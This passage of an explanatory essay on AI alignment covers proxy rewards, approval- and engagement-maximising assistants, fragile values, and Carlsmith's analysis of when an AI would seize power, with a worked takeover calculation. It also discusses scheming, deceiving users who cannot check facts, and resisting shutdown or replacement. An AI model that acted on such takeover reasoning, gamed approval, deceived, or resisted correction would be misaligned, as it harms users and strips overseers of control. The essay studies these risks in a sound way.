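The result depends on the assumptions. If a rule kept at least one unit of effort on accuracy, welfare would never fall below its starting level of 2.20. If welfare were p + a, it would stay at 10 however the assistant divided its effort.

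Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total welfare rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same eventually happens if they reward any other pair.

Raters usually prefer a well-explained correction to persuasive agreement with a mistake, so approval depends partly on accuracy. But raters can't reward accuracy they can't check, so a system that maximised approval would have no reason to get uncheckable facts right.

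The theorem covers goals that leave something out, but not goals that include everything and weigh it slightly wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error in the weights is enough to make an agent fail. The agent gets a large reward for reaching its goal, but then has to wait a very long time before it can get another. If the training reward also mistakenly gives a twentieth as much for remaining at a useful stage along the way, the agent gets the most reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

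Suppose the café owner's adviser earns 5 points for each conversation that leaves her encouraged and 100 points if her café succeeds, which takes 1,000 conversations. Helping her succeed then earns 0.1 points per conversation, while keeping her happily planning forever earns 5, which is 50 times as much.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

Soares claims that an AI that valued goodness only in the way humans value genetic fitness would not make a good future. He expects a powerful AI to find its own equivalents of contraception, which would let it get what it wanted without the part that was good for people. The best way to satisfy a goal is often extreme, and concepts that agree in ordinary life can differ most in extreme cases.

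On another page of their supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that an AI with millions of different wants might spend a millionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", which would be plenty for us. They argue that having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight. An AI that cared a little about people's wishes might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might keep people but edit them to suit its other preferences, as we might edit nature to remove agonising parasites.

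These examples are not meant as predictions. They show that a kind-sounding goal has many bad versions, but they don't show how likely training on human text is to produce one.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a miss that close. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too crude to produce an AI with every human value except music and freedom. He thinks it more likely that training will get some parts of the goal roughly right, and that an AI with more options will satisfy those parts in ways nobody hoped for.

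### Approval and engagement at full strength

A model that "maximises approval" could be pursuing a high recorded score, a pleased user, or what the user would approve of if she knew all the relevant facts. Good advice that gets a thumbs-up from a café owner achieves all three. But a very capable system would act quite differently depending on which one it pursued.

If the AI wanted high recorded scores, it could take control of the record, as Cotra feared, and would then have no use for the owner. If it wanted people to be pleased, it would still need people, but it could make them easier to please. For example, it might choose what they read, steer them away from anyone likely to contradict it, or eventually alter their brains. Informed approval would be much closer to the intended value, though a lot would still depend on which facts counted as relevant.

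An AI that maximised engagement would need people to keep talking. It could achieve this by being interesting, but also by leaving their problems half solved or discouraging them from seeing friends. If its goal was to maximise the total hours of future conversation, it would do best with as many talkers as possible, whether or not they were happy, and they might not even have to be human. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that existing recommendation systems, which often optimise measures of engagement, already contribute to addiction and misinformation.

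The worst of these outcomes require a system that plans far ahead and has the power to carry out its plans. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to become a better player. Similarly, a model that only wants this user to like this answer has little reason to take over the world. A conversation about a café wouldn't distinguish it from a model that wanted as much approval as possible over the next century.

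### Why faces come out with noses

Grace also doubts that small errors in values have to be catastrophic. She objects that Yudkowsky argued value is fragile by removing whole components, such as the dislike of boredom. Human faces are fragile in that sense too, because a face without a nose doesn't look typical. But networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, and Grace compares this to a person trying to write down human values from memory. She guesses that researchers' plans in 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote his essay, were more like writing values down from memory.

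She adds that people would probably disagree somewhat about values even after long reflection, so human values cover a range. A future shaped by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person's values. The risk then depends on how close training gets to the range and how close it needs to get, and nobody knows the latter. She asks pessimists to describe a set of values that a well-trained AI might plausibly have and that would be disastrous despite being almost human.

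AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives an example of how similar values could lead to very different outcomes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only or mainly about reducing suffering. The two groups have much in common and could agree about most everyday choices. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

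Having values within the human range doesn't guarantee a result that other humans would like. Carlsmith notes that the usual arguments for fragile values also apply to small differences between people. If that seems implausible, we should ask what makes AI different, and if it doesn't, we should worry more about powerful humans. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the x-risk argument avoids them.

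The comparison with faces has two weaknesses. First, photographs of faces show faces, whereas ratings only partly reflect what is good for people. If every photographer had smoothed their subjects' skin, a network would learn to produce smooth skin, and more photographs would only make it better at this. Second, a face generator produces typical faces, not the most face-like object possible. Carlsmith draws this distinction with cats. He thinks recognising an unusual cat requires a less exact concept than making the most cat-like image possible, because that image is optimised to fit the concept itself.

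Grace doubts that many systems will apply such pressure. She imagines a robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy. She argues that customers have reason to prefer systems like this, because a relentless maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would be a bad product. But she wrote this in 2022, and developers have since worked hard on systems that can pursue a task for hours and find ways round obstacles.

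### What an AI needs in order to refuse power

Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic after writing his essay, concedes more to the pessimists than Grace does. He accepts that if an AI's long-term goals aren't exactly right and it pursues them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He also accepts that current training probably can't get such goals exactly right, but he denies that disaster follows.

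Carlsmith first argues that people don't need to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI they would trust to run the universe without correction. By the usual arguments, even a sovereign with perfect values would take over, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Carlsmith wants AI systems that follow instructions and don't seize power at all.

Next, he argues that an AI's favourite outcome doesn't settle whether it will try to seize power. That also depends on how satisfied it is with its other options, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failure. To put invented numbers on this, suppose an AI values its present situation at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and subtracts 10 for the wrongdoing involved. With a 50% chance of success, trying is worth

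0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

so it stays put. With a 95% chance, trying is worth 85, and its aversion to wrongdoing would have to be at least 35 to hold it back. The same motives can therefore be safe in a system with few ways to gain power and dangerous in one with many. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover would cost the AI practically nothing, so that even a little ambition would be enough.

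An approval-seeking model might have little to gain from taking over. If it already received 95% of all the approval it could want, even a guaranteed takeover would add at most the remaining 5%. But if it always wanted approval from more people, its potential gain would have no such limit.

The motives Carlsmith relies on most are about actions rather than outcomes. Someone with a strict rule against lying asks whether what she is about to say is a lie. She would refuse to lie now even if that led her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies. Her rule only excludes options that involve lying, so it gives her no reason to push honesty to an extreme.

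Such a filter can also be slightly wrong. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people may disagree about strange hypotheticals, yet both be trustworthy in practice. Image classifiers can be reliable enough on new photographs even though they make mistakes no person would make, such as taking a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus. An AI with strange motives will therefore behave strangely in some possible situations, but it won't necessarily seize power in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith says nobody has shown that a slightly wrong set of motives for accepting correction would probably lead to catastrophe.

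His argument is less reassuring about approval. Suppose a model's version of honesty is "don't say anything false that the user would notice". This matches real honesty when the user can check the facts, but permits falsehoods when she can't. An error in rare situations may never matter, but this one would occur where honesty is most needed, because a system would have its best chance of deceiving people to gain power when they can't check what it says.

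Carlsmith also warns that an AI told to make money without lying might mislead people without technically lying, and might find another way to do so if that one is blocked. He adds that other aims will outweigh the AI's aversion to lying if the aversion is too weak, but if it is too strong, the AI may avoid any chance of a lie so carefully that it is useless.

He is also very worried about scheming, in which an AI behaves well only to hide its aims. The comparison with image classifiers doesn't help there, because a classifier isn't trying to mislead its testers. One commenter on his essay says we should expect a system that wanted only reward to behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control.

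Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to be constantly in situations unlike its training, because it would have many more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could make a system more capable only while it had no real opportunity to seize power, then test it at that level before giving it important work. They could also keep training it on the tasks it was doing. This would require patience from competing companies.

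Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems' strange motives to keep them from taking power. He hopes that less capable systems, about as obedient as today's, can do enough safety research to give people a better option before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### When a wide miss might be safer

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI whose values narrowly miss human ones could be worse than one whose values miss by a long way. An AI that wanted only paperclips might kill everyone but would have no wish to create minds that could suffer, whereas an AI that cared about minds in slightly the wrong way might create enormous numbers of them.

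In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates suffer from severe depression or anxiety. In a more extreme example, which he hopes is unrealistic, the AI has learned human values perfectly but an error reverses their sign. It then makes the world as bad as possible by human standards, and it does more harm the better it understands those values.

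His everyday parallel is the 2016 hacking of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide asked whether an email warning Podesta to change his password was real. An IT staffer meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", which helped the hackers get in, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

If Tomasik is right, the risk of a near miss is close to zero when nobody tries to align AI, rises as people get better at it, and falls again as they approach perfection. More alignment research could then increase this risk for a while. He illustrates the stakes with a rough calculation in which the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could prevent at most that millionth, whereas an AI with that goal reversed would produce all the suffering that is possible. On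 these figures, a chance of reversal above one in a million would outweigh the benefit.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that risks of suffering on this scale are comparable to the risk of extinction in severity and probability. Tomasik himself says he has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall. Even an AI with a faulty idea of happiness might still avoid causing the worst agony, while a paperclip maximiser might simulate suffering animals if the results were useful to it.

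An engagement maximiser is closer than a paperclip maximiser to what Tomasik fears, because its goal requires someone to engage. It is harder to see how ordinary training would produce a goal with its sign reversed. The nearest case is the GPT-4o model that turned malicious after training on insecure code, and researchers easily repaired that model.

### Correction, and a narrower target

That repair was possible because the researchers still controlled the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much such control can help. In another version of their model, the person checks the robot at regular intervals and can switch it off or give it a new goal, which is to improve whatever currently matters most to her.

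In the example with ten units of effort, the developers would reward pleasantness at first, because the assistant spends only one unit on it. They would stop once it spent five. Suppose they check every month. At one check the assistant is spending 4.9 units on pleasantness, so they let it continue. If it shifts one unit a month, it reaches 5.9 before the next check, and welfare is 3.19 instead of the best possible 3.22. If it shifts 4.9 units a month, it reaches 9.8 and welfare falls to 0.67.

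Their guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. The robot must also not waste resources, or the person's only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, and it must not stop her from changing its goal. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because nothing about the model prevented this. A model that could resist replacement would do far more harm, even if it flattered people no more than GPT-4o did.

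This is a strong argument for aiming at something narrower than human values. An AI that follows instructions doesn't need to know in advance exactly how much novelty or freedom a good future should contain, as long as people can change their instructions when they see the results. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI's willingness to accept correction matters more in practice than having exactly the right idea of what people want. But they think this willingness would be hard to preserve as the AI grew more capable, because the AI would have to let people interfere with its plans.

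An obedient AI could also do great harm for a bad master. In a talk on his essay, Carlsmith suggests that a conscientious objector may be a better model for AI than a butler. Such an AI would refuse to take part in something abhorrent but wouldn't resist if its developers decided to retrain it or shut it down.

Following instructions has close substitutes too, because raters can reward a model only for appearing to follow them. Suppose the café owner tells a model to be brutally honest about her plan. A model that follows instructions will work out that she is going to lose £3,600 a month, whereas one that acts to get her approval may criticise the name of the café and the colour of the chairs.
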